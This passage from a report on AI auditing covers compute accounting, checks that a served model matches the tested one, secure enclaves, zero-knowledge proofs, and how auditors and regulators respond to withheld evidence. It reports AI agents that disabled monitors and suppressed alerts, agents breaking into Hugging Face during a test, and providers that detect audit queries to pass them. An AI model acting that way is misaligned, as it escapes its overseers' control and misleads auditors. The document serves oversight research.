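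Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector respond in stages, first asking for clarification, then investigating specific points, and only later demanding more intrusive checks or a temporary halt to the cluster. In the example, she might begin with the largest blocks of unexplained time, since 8,000 chips working together for a month are harder to explain as accidents than thousands of scattered crashes.

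### Six layers of verification

Sensors, network records and re-runs can each fail, so Baker and colleagues propose combining six largely independent layers of verification. They designed these for treaties between states that may be determined to cheat, and for activities that use thousands of advanced chips over several months. Each layer would have to answer four questions:

- Did the developer do the declared work as described?
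- Does that work follow the rules?
- Did the declared chips do anything else?
- Are there any undeclared chips?

| Layer | What it would establish | What it assumes | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Which software, models and data each chip used | Nobody has tampered with the chips or their manufacture | Some features are already common, but current versions are probably hackable |
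| Network taps | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | Both sides trust the taps, and the taps cover every relevant connection | Inspectors could add some versions to existing chips; the strongest need new hardware |
| Physical sensors, with re-running | Whether declared work is repeatable and adds up to the chips' total use | The sensors are secure, and inspectors can predict what declared work should look like | Researchers have tested parts on single chips and in simulations |
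| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about, including hidden data centres | Enough people know, and at least one will report | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Those involved cannot all lie convincingly | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases or projects | Agencies can find evidence that others will believe | Already exists; hard for third parties to check |

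Several layers of verification are useful because they fail for different reasons. A company might find a way round a power meter, for example, but this would not stop one of its engineers from reporting the hidden run. If each of three layers misses 30 percent of violations, and they fail independently, only 2.7 percent of violations escape all three. If two of the layers depend on the same flawed chip and always fail together, the figure rises to 9 percent. These percentages are illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones.

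Baker and colleagues also warn that a verification system is only as strong as its weakest check. Suppose inspectors would catch 95 percent of undeclared work on declared chips but only 20 percent on undeclared ones. A developer that knew this would use undeclared chips, and better sensors in the declared data centres would not detect that work.

The report is a working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, based on existing research and 18 interviews with experts. According to the report, it will probably remain possible to evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. That makes the three layers that depend on people the most usable now. An auditor of a single company would normally have no help from intelligence agencies but, unlike a treaty inspector, may be able to compare the company's chips with its accounts and tax records.

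Baker and colleagues warn that inspectors with the access these layers provide could leak secrets, slow innovation or gain too much power themselves. They therefore propose limiting checks to very large amounts of computing and using technology that shows inspectors as little as possible.

### What chip records miss

Checks restricted to large-scale computing would miss small training runs. Training a large model from scratch takes a great deal of computing, but adapting one may not. A hundred chips running for three days would use 0.01 percent of the example developer's monthly capacity, far less than any realistic margin of error. Such a run could still matter if, for instance, it removed a model's safeguards.

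The accounts also cover only the chips that the auditor knows about. A developer may rent computing from several cloud companies or share it with a partner, and if the accounts omit one contract, they also omit everything the developer did under it. Cloud companies' customer records could help reveal missing contracts, as suppliers' invoices do for an accountant. They would not help much once a model has left the developer's data centres. Shavit notes that people can copy a trained model without detection and run it on far less specialised hardware than it took to create.

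Even with a complete account of every chip, an auditor would also learn little about how people use an approved model. The chips do much the same work whether a customer asks for help with a school essay or with a fraud, and the auditor would correctly record both as serving customers.

Compute accounting can miss some of the most serious incidents because they need little computing or take place during declared work. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation that OpenAI had set up, so compute accounting would have correctly shown chips running a cyber evaluation. It also would not identify the 50 bad transcripts in the running example, because an agent that switches off a monitor uses no more computing than one that leaves it on. It could expose the undeclared research agent that produced them, but only if that agent ran on enough chips to leave a noticeable gap in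 the accounts.

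## How can the real system be checked without giving away secrets?

Compute accounting can show an auditor that a developer's chips were serving customers, but not that they were serving the model she tested. To check that, she needs evidence from the model itself, which is what developers have the best reasons to protect.

### Why developers withhold material

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessors need documents, test results and sometimes hands-on access to a model. But it says developers should give them "only the minimum information necessary" and protect training data and model weights in particular. Before developers share any secrets, the Forum also wants assessors to show that they can keep them.

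Stolen weights would do the most lasting damage, because a thief who copies the file can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't get the copy back. Every extra person or computer with access gives thieves another target. Trade secrets are easier to leak by accident. A rival might save months of experiments by learning how a developer trains its models, and an evaluator who changes jobs will still remember what she saw.

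Some of the secrets belong to customers, who never agreed to show an auditor the medical questions or unreleased code that their transcripts may contain. The Forum adds that a full description of a model's safeguards could help people get round them. Companies also risk losing legal privilege, which generally lets them keep conversations with their lawyers confidential. In most American courts, a company that voluntarily shows an outsider a record of such a conversation loses this privilege, and someone suing the company could then demand the record too.

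These are good reasons, but each justifies withholding less than a developer might like. The risk of theft justifies refusing to send an evaluator a copy of the weights, but not refusing to let her test them on the developer's own machines. Legal privilege protects what employees told the lawyers, not the underlying facts, so an auditor can still ask for the logs of an incident when the lawyers' report on it is privileged. It is hard to see how any of these reasons would justify hiding from an auditor how many models a company runs.

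Deciding who sets the necessary minimum is harder. The Forum tells reviewers to watch for "selective use of supportive data while dismissing contradictory findings". If the developer chooses what reviewers receive, they may never see the contradictory findings.

### Inspecting a factory with the equipment covered

Governments face a harsher version of this problem in arms control. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an agreement needs enough monitoring to reveal cheating, but the same monitoring can show an enemy where and how to attack. Often no level of monitoring is both sufficient and safe, so the two sides keep arming. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

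AI developers are in a better position than rival states because an auditor is not a competitor and can sign a confidentiality agreement. But developers can use the same two solutions: making each disclosure less harmful, or getting more assurance from it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is meant to allow inspections while protecting secrets. Any member state can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another, including a private chemical plant with valuable secrets. The inspectors and the host then negotiate what the inspectors may see, an arrangement called managed access. The host can use several protective measures, most of which have a rough equivalent for AI.

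| What the host may do under the convention | What an AI developer could do |
|---|---|
| Cover sensitive equipment and remove papers from offices | Hide the lines of code that reveal the model's design |
| Limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present | Let the evaluator's software report a score and nothing else |
| Have inspectors choose a certain number of buildings instead of entering them all | Let the evaluator choose which transcripts to read |
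| In exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site | Let one member of the evaluator's team read the material and report a conclusion |

A host that gives inspectors less than full access must make every reasonable effort to address their concern another way. The inspectors report how much access they got and how much the host cooperated. Under the same rule, a developer could still refuse to show an evaluator a privileged incident report, but it would have to give her the logs or an interview with the engineer on duty instead.

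Nobody knows how well managed access would work against a determined cheat. By 2025 no state had requested a challenge inspection, though several had held practice ones. Managed access also depends on people, who may remember what they saw or fail to notice what is under the cover. Several newer methods are meant to give an auditor an answer without anyone having to see the secret.

### Is the tested model the one customers get?

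The least intrusive check compares what two systems write, without looking inside either. The auditor collects answers from the model the developer let her test, buys ordinary access to the public service and collects answers there too, then checks whether both sets could have come from the same model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked out how to do this with few questions. In their main experiment, both systems continue the same 25 snippets of text about ten times each, with the same setting for randomness. The auditor then takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same word or character. Let A be the average count for two answers from the tested model, B the average for two from the public service, and C the average for one answer from each. She calculates

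A + B − 2C.

If the two systems are identical, A, B and C are about equal and the result is close to zero. If A and B are both 12 but C is only 9, the result is 6. To see whether chance could explain a 6, she can shuffle the answers between the two piles a thousand times, recalculating the result each time. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles give a result of 6 or more, she concludes that the systems differ.

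In simulations, the test typically caught altered models 77 percent of the time. The alterations included hidden watermarks and quantization, storing a model's weights less precisely so that it takes fewer resources to run. The test caught every swap of one model for another except between closely related models, where it succeeded about three quarters of the time. More than half the time, it also caught a model that had received just 42 steps of extra training.

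Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so the originals were available for comparison. Eleven services differed from them, some by as much as an entirely different model would, and each audit cost less than $1. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers tested and one of those that passed every test. The article declares this, and says that the company learned nothing of the research before publication.)

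A provider that wants to pass an audit can make cheating much harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model, and another that recognises likely audit questions and gives those to the genuine model, much as Volkswagen's cars recognised a laboratory test. Asking a model to identify itself is little use, because a hidden instruction can make it claim to be another one. Writing style is not much more reliable, since programs trained to recognise a model's writing did no better than guessing at telling a full-precision model from its quantized version. Auditors can at least make themselves harder to recognise by using ordinary customer accounts and sending requests that look like real work.

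Honest providers are also difficult to check because they rarely run a model in exactly the same way. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, compared 15 pairs of providers that were supposedly offering the same model and detected a difference in 14, which they attribute to precision and low-level software. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that the instructions a provider adds to each request can cause a text-based test to flag that provider wrongly. It proposes comparing which tools an AI agent chooses, rather than the text it writes.

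An auditor who tolerates all these honest differences may also miss dishonest ones. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, simulated providers that secretly answered about a tenth of 200 requests with another model. A version of Gao's test, adapted to accept a range of legitimate settings, caught none of these providers.

*API-TAIL* proposes a method that examines individual answers. It uses the genuine model to calculate how improbable the wording of each answer is. It then finds the one randomness setting that best fits the whole batch, which accounts for most of the honest variation, and counts the answers that still look too improbable. In the four main experiments, the method caught between 33 and 100 percent of the providers that swapped a tenth of their answers, and it falsely accused honest providers at most 7 percent of the time. The requests for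 each audit cost less than 16 cents.

However, it never detected one substitute, even with 400 requests. This was an older version of the genuine model, served from its developer's own platform with default settings. When another company served the same older version, 200 requests were enough to detect it 69 percent of the time. So a provider's settings can hide a swap, and they can also make it look as if a swap has happened when it hasn't.

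Rare swaps are even harder to detect. When 30 percent of requests were diverted, Zhang and colleagues' method succeeded 85 percent of the time on average, and only for pairs of models that differ enough to tell apart. If a developer diverted 1 percent of requests, a batch of 200 would have a 13 percent chance of including none of them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Gao's test on unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It warns against treating a pass as proof that a service always uses the model it claims to offer, because the test covers only the samples checked.

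Unlike these researchers, auditors who work with a developer can ask for the exact settings of the public service and collect their comparison answers under the same ones. The test can then be stricter, because fewer differences will have innocent causes, and the developer has to explain any that remain. An embedded evaluator who can run the developer's own weights could also use a method like the one in *API-TAIL*, which outsiders can't apply to a secret model.

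### Testing a model on a chip that hides it

Comparing answers shows only that two systems behave alike. A chip can give more direct evidence by signing a statement about the software it is running, which is called hardware attestation. Evaluators can combine this with a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory is supposed to be unreadable even to the computer's owner.

Enclaves have so far been used mainly to protect test questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that, for an outside test, either the evaluator used to have to give the developer the questions, which the model might later train on, or the developer had to give the evaluator the model's weights. In an enclave, the model can be tested without the developer seeing the questions or the evaluator seeing the weights.

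Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out the steps:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree to a test, and one of them starts an enclave in a cloud data centre.
2. As the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of its software. It signs the hashes with a key derived from a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. Both sides check the signature and compare the hashes with the ones they expect. They include a new random number in the request, so nobody can answer with an old statement.
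4. Each side uploads its code, and the other approves it. They can keep some lines hidden if a program confirms that those lines use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. The developer sends its weights and the evaluator sends her questions, both encrypted, and the enclave decrypts them inside its protected memory.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides agreed should have them, and shuts down.

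The two sides can agree that only the evaluator receives the results in the sixth step, so the developer can't read the answers and pass on only the best ones. The developer can still refuse to approve a test in the fourth step, and if it started the enclave, it can also switch the enclave off.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, first tried this for AI evaluation in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The computers took 71 seconds to transfer the files, run the test and return the result. People spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run, even though they were all on the same call.

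That trial used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's questions. The outside researcher could also see the model's full design, which a developer would normally want to hide. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial did not achieve the main goal of protecting two organisations' real secrets.

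In a pilot announced in August 2026, Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model small enough to run on a single Nvidia H100 chip. AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, tested it with questions no model had processed before, on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own secret questions. The setup hid the questions and answers from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators.

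The technical report on the pilot shows that the procedure can work, but not how the model performed, because it doesn't give the model's scores. Its authors all come from organisations that took part. The report puts the extra computing at less than 5 percent, but that figure comes from Nvidia, which makes the chip, and wasn't measured in the pilot. The main burden was again the time people spent on legal agreements and code review. NIST, the US standards institute, is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that meet developers' security requirements, and plans to use what it learns in voluntary standards.

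An auditor still has to trust several parties. The manufacturer has to keep its signing keys safe, and neither side can rebuild the lowest layer of software, which belongs to the maker of the processor. In the Google pilot, some of Google's own code also stayed hidden without passing the check in the fourth step, because rewriting it would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, so Google helped vouch for a test of its own model.

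Someone with physical access to a server may be able to break an enclave's protection alone, although Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which they placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from protected areas and could forge attestations. A data centre's owner has the physical access this attack requires. In the pilot the owner was Google, though there is no sign that it tried such an attack. An auditor who wants protection from a dishonest developer would do better to use a data centre that belongs to neither side, as the 2024 trial did by renting from Microsoft.

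### Proving a claim about a hidden model

To use a zero-knowledge proof, the developer first commits to its weights or training data by handing over a fingerprint of them. It later makes a claim about them, such as "this model gave this answer", and supplies a mathematical proof that the claim is true of whatever matches the fingerprint. The auditor checks the proof on her own computer and learns nothing else about the weights or data. The proof does not depend on who made the chip or who owns the data centre.

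It may seem odd that she can check a huge calculation without repeating it. Most of the work in running a model consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, known as matrices. Suppose the developer claims that A × B = C. The auditor picks a random column of numbers, r, and checks whether

A × (B × r) = C × r.

If C is wrong, it will almost certainly fail this check. For tables with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, the check takes about 300 million multiplications, while computing A × B in the ordinary way takes a trillion. Many modern proof systems use more elaborate random checks of this kind and keep A, B and C hidden behind commitments.

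*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit et al., 2024) applied such proofs to auditing. The developer publishes fingerprints of its dataset and its weights, with a proof that training on that dataset produced those weights. An auditor can then ask, for example, whether the dataset contains a particular copyrighted work, and the developer sends the answer with a second proof. The method worked for image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, with little or no loss of accuracy. It kept the weights and data secret, but not the model's design.

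The proof of training helps the auditor check that the list of training data is complete. Without it, a developer could leave embarrassing documents off the list. If the proof covers all of training, including the starting weights, the auditor can detect the omission, because training on only the listed data would produce different weights from those of the finished model.

The obstacle is that the developer needs a great deal of computing to produce a proof, though an auditor can check it quickly. Gao and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which proving one prediction by a small image-recognition network took 41 minutes. In 2024, a system called zkLLM proved a single run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At that rate, one machine would need about ten days to prove the answers to a test of 1,000 questions, which is slow but possible. But Trask and colleagues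 note that the leading models now exceed a trillion parameters, so a 13-billion-parameter model is little more than 1 percent of that size.

Training is much harder to prove. Kaizen, also from 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image network with 10 million parameters, using 16 pictures per step. At that rate, proving a million steps one after another would take more than 28 years. Newer work tries to make proofs less demanding. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a language model's calculation layer by layer, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) aims to prove language model training efficiently. For now, re-running a random sample of training stages is a more practical check on a large model, even though someone has to see the checkpoints.

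An auditor who relies on a proof still has to trust the mathematics and the program that turned the claim into equations. Proof systems usually work with whole numbers, so the developer proves something about a rounded copy of its model. The auditor would need to check that the copy behaves like the original, perhaps with Gao's test.

### Which model did the developer submit?

Suppose the developer in the running example does everything right with its coding agent. An auditor tests the agent's model in an enclave, a proof shows which data the model was trained on, and a comparison of answers confirms that customers get the same model. This evidence is sound, but no check on the coding agent can reveal the internal research agent that produced the 50 bad transcripts.

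A developer could also submit a model it does not use. The technical report on the Google pilot does not describe any check that the weights in the enclave were the ones used in Google's public service. An attestation or a proof can rule out such a substitution only if it is linked to the system in use.

One way is to run the public service in enclaves as well. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes letting users verify that the model they are using has passed an audit. The test enclave could sign a statement linking the score to the fingerprint of the weights, and the enclave serving a customer could show that it had loaded weights with the same fingerprint. Parts of this already exist. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites a Microsoft service that runs a language model in an enclave and publishes which versions of the model, the surrounding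 software and the instructions it has approved.

A fingerprint of the weights alone would still match if the developer changed the instructions or switched off a filter, so the auditor needs a fingerprint of every part that could change her findings, including the monitors.

Even then, she learns what is running only where a customer or an evaluator asks. To rule out an unlisted model, she would need attestations from every chip the company uses, which neither pilot attempted.

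### Repeating the checks

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that reviews of a developer's safety argument are only "point-in-time", and so are these technical checks. An attestation or proof covers only one version of a model, and a developer that updates its model every week produces 52 versions a year.

Comparing answers is cheap enough to repeat often. Gao and colleagues point out that an auditor can compare a service's answers with its earlier ones, without the weights or any help from the developer. At their prices, a daily test would cost less than $365 a year. But if each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, she can expect about 18 false alarms a year from a service that never changed. She could use a stricter threshold, or repeat any test that raises an alarm and investigate only if the second test also raises one.

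Any change to a fingerprinted part of an attested service shows up the next time someone checks, but the fingerprint does not show how much the change matters. Correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions and switching off a monitor both produce a completely new fingerprint, so the auditor has to look at what changed and decide which tests to run again.

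## What follows when access is refused or evidence is incomplete?

Every check described so far needs the developer's cooperation at some point, whether to open the log store, approve the test that runs in the enclave or let the auditor meet an engineer. A developer that expects a bad result can refuse to cooperate or hold back slightly. If it faces no consequences for doing so, the checks will mostly catch developers that didn't expect to fail.

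Suppose an honest answer would cost a developer €50 million in a delayed launch and lost customers. The developer gains by withholding it if the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery is less than €50 million. An auditor always notices an open refusal, so a penalty of just over €50 million is enough to deter one. If a quiet omission has only a 10 percent chance of being discovered, the penalty has to exceed €500 million. An auditor can penalize open refusals through what she writes in her report. Deterrence of quiet omissions requires either someone with the power to impose large penalties or a better chance of discovering omissions.

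### How financial auditors respond to a refusal

A scope limitation is a restriction that kept an auditor from obtaining evidence needed for a conclusion. The main international rule on what to do about one is an auditing standard, reproduced by South Africa's audit regulator in IRBA's *ISA 705 (Revised)*. If a company's managers restrict an audit that is already under way, and this is likely to affect the auditor's opinion, the auditor has to take these steps:

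1. Ask the managers to lift the restriction.
2. If they refuse, tell the people who oversee them, usually the board, and look for other evidence that would answer the same question. If there is enough, the refusal no longer limits the audit.
3. If there is not enough, judge how much damage any undetected errors could do to the accounts as a whole.
4. Choose the opinion accordingly, and explain in the report why the evidence was missing.

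The third step depends on the terms "material" and "pervasive". An error is material if it is large or important enough to affect readers' decisions. It is pervasive if, for example, it spreads beyond specific items in the accounts or is fundamental to understanding them.

| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found errors | Qualified opinion: the accounts are sound except for these errors | Adverse opinion: the accounts are wrong |
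| The auditor could not get the evidence | Qualified opinion: the accounts are sound except for the possible effects of what she could not check | Withdrawal from the audit or, if that is not practicable or legal, a disclaimer: she gives no opinion |

An auditor who disclaims an opinion on a company's accounts can't approve part of them in the same report. She must also describe any other problems she knows of that would have changed her opinion, so the company can't hide a known error by blocking the rest of the audit. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), the latest Irish edition, keeps the same decision rule.

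The American standard, PCAOB's *AS 3105* (2017), is harder on clients that obstruct. If the client imposes restrictions that significantly limit the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion. The auditor must describe the limits of the audit in her own report and may not leave this to the client's notes to the accounts. A qualified opinion must refer to the possible errors in the accounts, so "Except for the limitation on our work" is unacceptable because it refers to the restriction instead.

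### A refused request for incident logs

According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California's attorney general cites OpenAI's own report, from early October, that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Suppose a developer claims that every time an agent switched off a monitor over the past year, its staff noticed within an hour. An auditor asks for the incident logs, and the developer refuses because they contain customers' data.

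She first asks the developer to reconsider, then takes the matter to its board. She also proposes alternatives, such as reading the logs on the developer's premises with customers' names removed, or comparing the security team's alerts with the monitors' uptime records. If she can learn from one of these how long each monitor was off and when staff noticed, she can report on the claim as usual.

If none of them works, her report depends on what is missing. If the developer withheld only the logs for one product that accounts for 3 percent of its agents' work, she could write that the claim is fairly stated except for the possible effects of any incidents in that product. But if the developer withheld all the logs, every statement it makes about its monitors is in doubt, and she should withdraw or disclaim an opinion, even if everything else she saw was excellent. If she gets the logs and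 finds 50 cases that nobody noticed for days, her opinion is adverse.

Accountants can measure a missing item against a company's total assets, but AI auditors have no equivalent measure. Even if only 3 percent of the logs are missing, they might include the one incident that matters, and a qualified opinion would then be too mild. For the most serious kinds of incident, an auditor would do better to treat any unexplained gap in the logs as pervasive.

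The effect of an auditor's opinion also depends on who relies on it. A listed company whose auditor disclaims an opinion is in serious trouble, because regulators, stock exchanges and lenders normally require properly audited accounts. An AI developer could receive the same disclaimer and still launch its model the next day. Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to change this, including audit requirements in government purchasing, particularly in health and defence, and clearer rules on whether insurance covers harm from AI. If customers or insurers demanded a clean opinion, a developer that received a disclaimer could lose sales or insurance cover, even without any new penalty.

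### What AI evaluators promise to disclose

AI evaluators have begun to write their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1. SecureBio, which helped write it, says that under the standard it discloses in its public reports when its access to a model was insufficient, and the likely effect on its judgement of the risk. Developers can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information but have "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". If SecureBio does redact something, it states whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

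These rules deal with several of the gaps in the contracts that evaluators signed in 2026. They are weaker than the accounting standard in one respect, because SecureBio's account of them contains no rule for when missing evidence must change the verdict. An evaluator could follow them and still write "we found no serious risk", with a note further down that the developer had refused access to the logs. An accountant would have to put the exception in the opinion itself, or give no opinion. The placement matters because many readers aren't suspicious enough when evidence is missing.

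A disclosure standard also helps only if the report is published. SecureBio's current work for Anthropic is in the tier where publication needs the company's approval. Anthropic could therefore accept that it has no right to remove an unfavourable finding and still block publication of the whole review. To prevent that, the evaluator would need the right to publish at least a short statement of what it examined, what it asked for and what it did not get.

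### Letting somebody else settle the dispute

An evaluator and a developer may honestly disagree about whether she needs a document. Under most current agreements, the developer wins because it has the document. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose giving the decision to an arbitrator. (Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations in the evaluation field, which would gain from more and better-protected evaluations.)

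Before testing begins, the evaluator would record what she wants to find out and what evidence she needs. The body that licenses evaluators would check that her requests are proportionate. A developer that objected to a request would have to propose an alternative. If the two sides could not agree, the arbitrator would decide whether the alternative was good enough, and that decision would be final and legally binding. If evidence was still missing, the evaluator could report "insufficient evidence" as a full result, separate from a pass or a failure, so a developer could not claim a pass by withholding material.

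Sometimes the party under review doesn't have the evidence. Kalkar and colleagues cite a study of Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which depended on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, for data from its automated system. The agency failed to give the state's auditor credible and complete data in time, which hampered later audits. A hospital or bank that uses a developer's model would have the same difficulty, so Kalkar and colleagues want developers required to answer evaluators who examine their customers' systems.

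Their arbitrator would rule on access. They don't propose a specific procedure for disputed redactions, but their plan contains much of what one would need. The licensing body would receive the full report and the public a shorter statement, so somebody with authority could compare the two and judge whether a removed passage contained a trade secret. As a further safeguard, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that contracts could have a third party hold evaluators' notes in escrow. In the case of the engineer who tells Apollo that a monitor was off for two weeks, an arbitrator could read the notes and question both sides in private, then decide what Apollo may publish.

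California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets a developer remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the safety documents it has to publish. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow, and keep the full text for five years. Large developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The redaction rule does not cover outside evaluators' reports, but it could serve as a model for a rule that does.

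### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers that no outside evaluator has obtained by negotiation. The act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, in the EU. These duties began in August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models they had already released. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines since August 2, 2026.

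Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over the documentation the act prescribes and any other information needed to assess compliance. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate the model to assess compliance if that information is insufficient, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and demand access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group that commented on draft rules for these powers in April, the draft specified that "technical means" include the model's weights, the computers it runs on and every level of access the provider's employees have.

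Under Article 101, a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a request, refuses access to a model, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rule against incomplete information matters most here because it applies even when everything a developer sends is genuine. If the Commission asked for every transcript in which an agent interfered with a monitor, a developer that had 50 and sent none of them would be breaking the law.

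For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, far more than the €50 million an honest answer would cost in the opening example. But with a 10 percent chance of discovery, the expected fine for an omission is at most €60 million, and the Commission may well impose less than the maximum. The law therefore deters refusals much more strongly than omissions, unless independent evidence, such as a victim's report or an employee's tip, makes discovery more likely.

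The Commission's powers also have gaps. Like Grossman's house buyer, it has to know what to ask for. The act's preamble says the duties generally should not apply to a model that a company uses purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights, so the internal research agent in the running example might fall outside the act. The Commission must also protect trade secrets, so it may learn a good deal that the public doesn't.

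The code of practice for these models is voluntary, though companies can use it to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models before release. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, they must count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. This resembles a scope limitation in an audit, except that the developer judges how much the missing evidence matters.

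The code also makes it harder for a developer to claim that a record no longer exists. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories keep the model's documentation up to date and preserve it for at least ten years after release.

### An older law with the same kind of powers

The Commission has had longer to use similar powers under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises. The auditors return a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one, and must explain anything they could not examine. A platform can remove confidential material from the published report, but it must send the Commission the full version and its reasons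 for each removal.

The act also lets researchers approved by a national regulator obtain a platform's internal data to study risks to society, under detailed rules in force since October 2025. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request only if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. The platform must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. Kalkar and colleagues propose much the same procedure for AI and cite this one as a precedent.

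The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking these rules, and up to 1 percent for giving the Commission an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. In December 2025 it imposed its first fine under the act, €120 million on X, partly because X had obstructed researchers' access to public data. Two months earlier, it had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were also making such access too difficult.

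The fine shows that refusing access can cost a company money, but it came two years after the Commission opened its case against X. An AI developer might replace its main model several times in two years, and the evidence would then concern systems that nobody uses. A regulator that wants evidence before a release needs an interim remedy, such as delaying the release until the developer answers.

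### What American law requires

American law requires much less so far. Kalkar and colleagues list the measures that concern independent verifiers.

| Measure | Status in autumn 2026 | What a developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July | Large developers need an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Enacted in September | Nothing; it lets the state designate qualified verification organisations |
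| California AB 1405 | Enacted in September | Nothing; AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted in May | Nothing; up to five approved organisations take part in a pilot |
| FRONTIER AI Act | A federal bill, introduced in July and not yet passed by October | Very large developers would need an assessment every six months by a licensed verifier |

Only the Illinois law requires developers to admit an auditor, who must be competent and financially independent of the developer. The duty to admit auditors will achieve little, though, if an auditor can still sign a clean report after the developer refuses to share its incident logs. The California laws regulate evaluators but don't require developers to use them. Connecticut offers a reward instead of a penalty by letting companies that pass use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases.

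The White House Accord of September 2026 partly overlaps with these laws. Its signatories pledged to have internal controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. President Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. A developer could honour the pledge by hiring an auditor and still refuse her the logs. It would face only criticism, and only if the auditor's contract allowed her to disclose the refusal.

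Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an attack that could kill 50 or more people. As they describe it, an evaluation that found nothing because the developer withheld evidence would trigger no action.

### Does California's suit allege hidden incidents?

A government can sometimes obtain records without an AI law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October 2026 and sued the company on November 16, under laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The lawsuit's central claim is that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

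The incident count in the complaint came from OpenAI, which told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Nobody has confirmed that each incident was an attack on an outsider.

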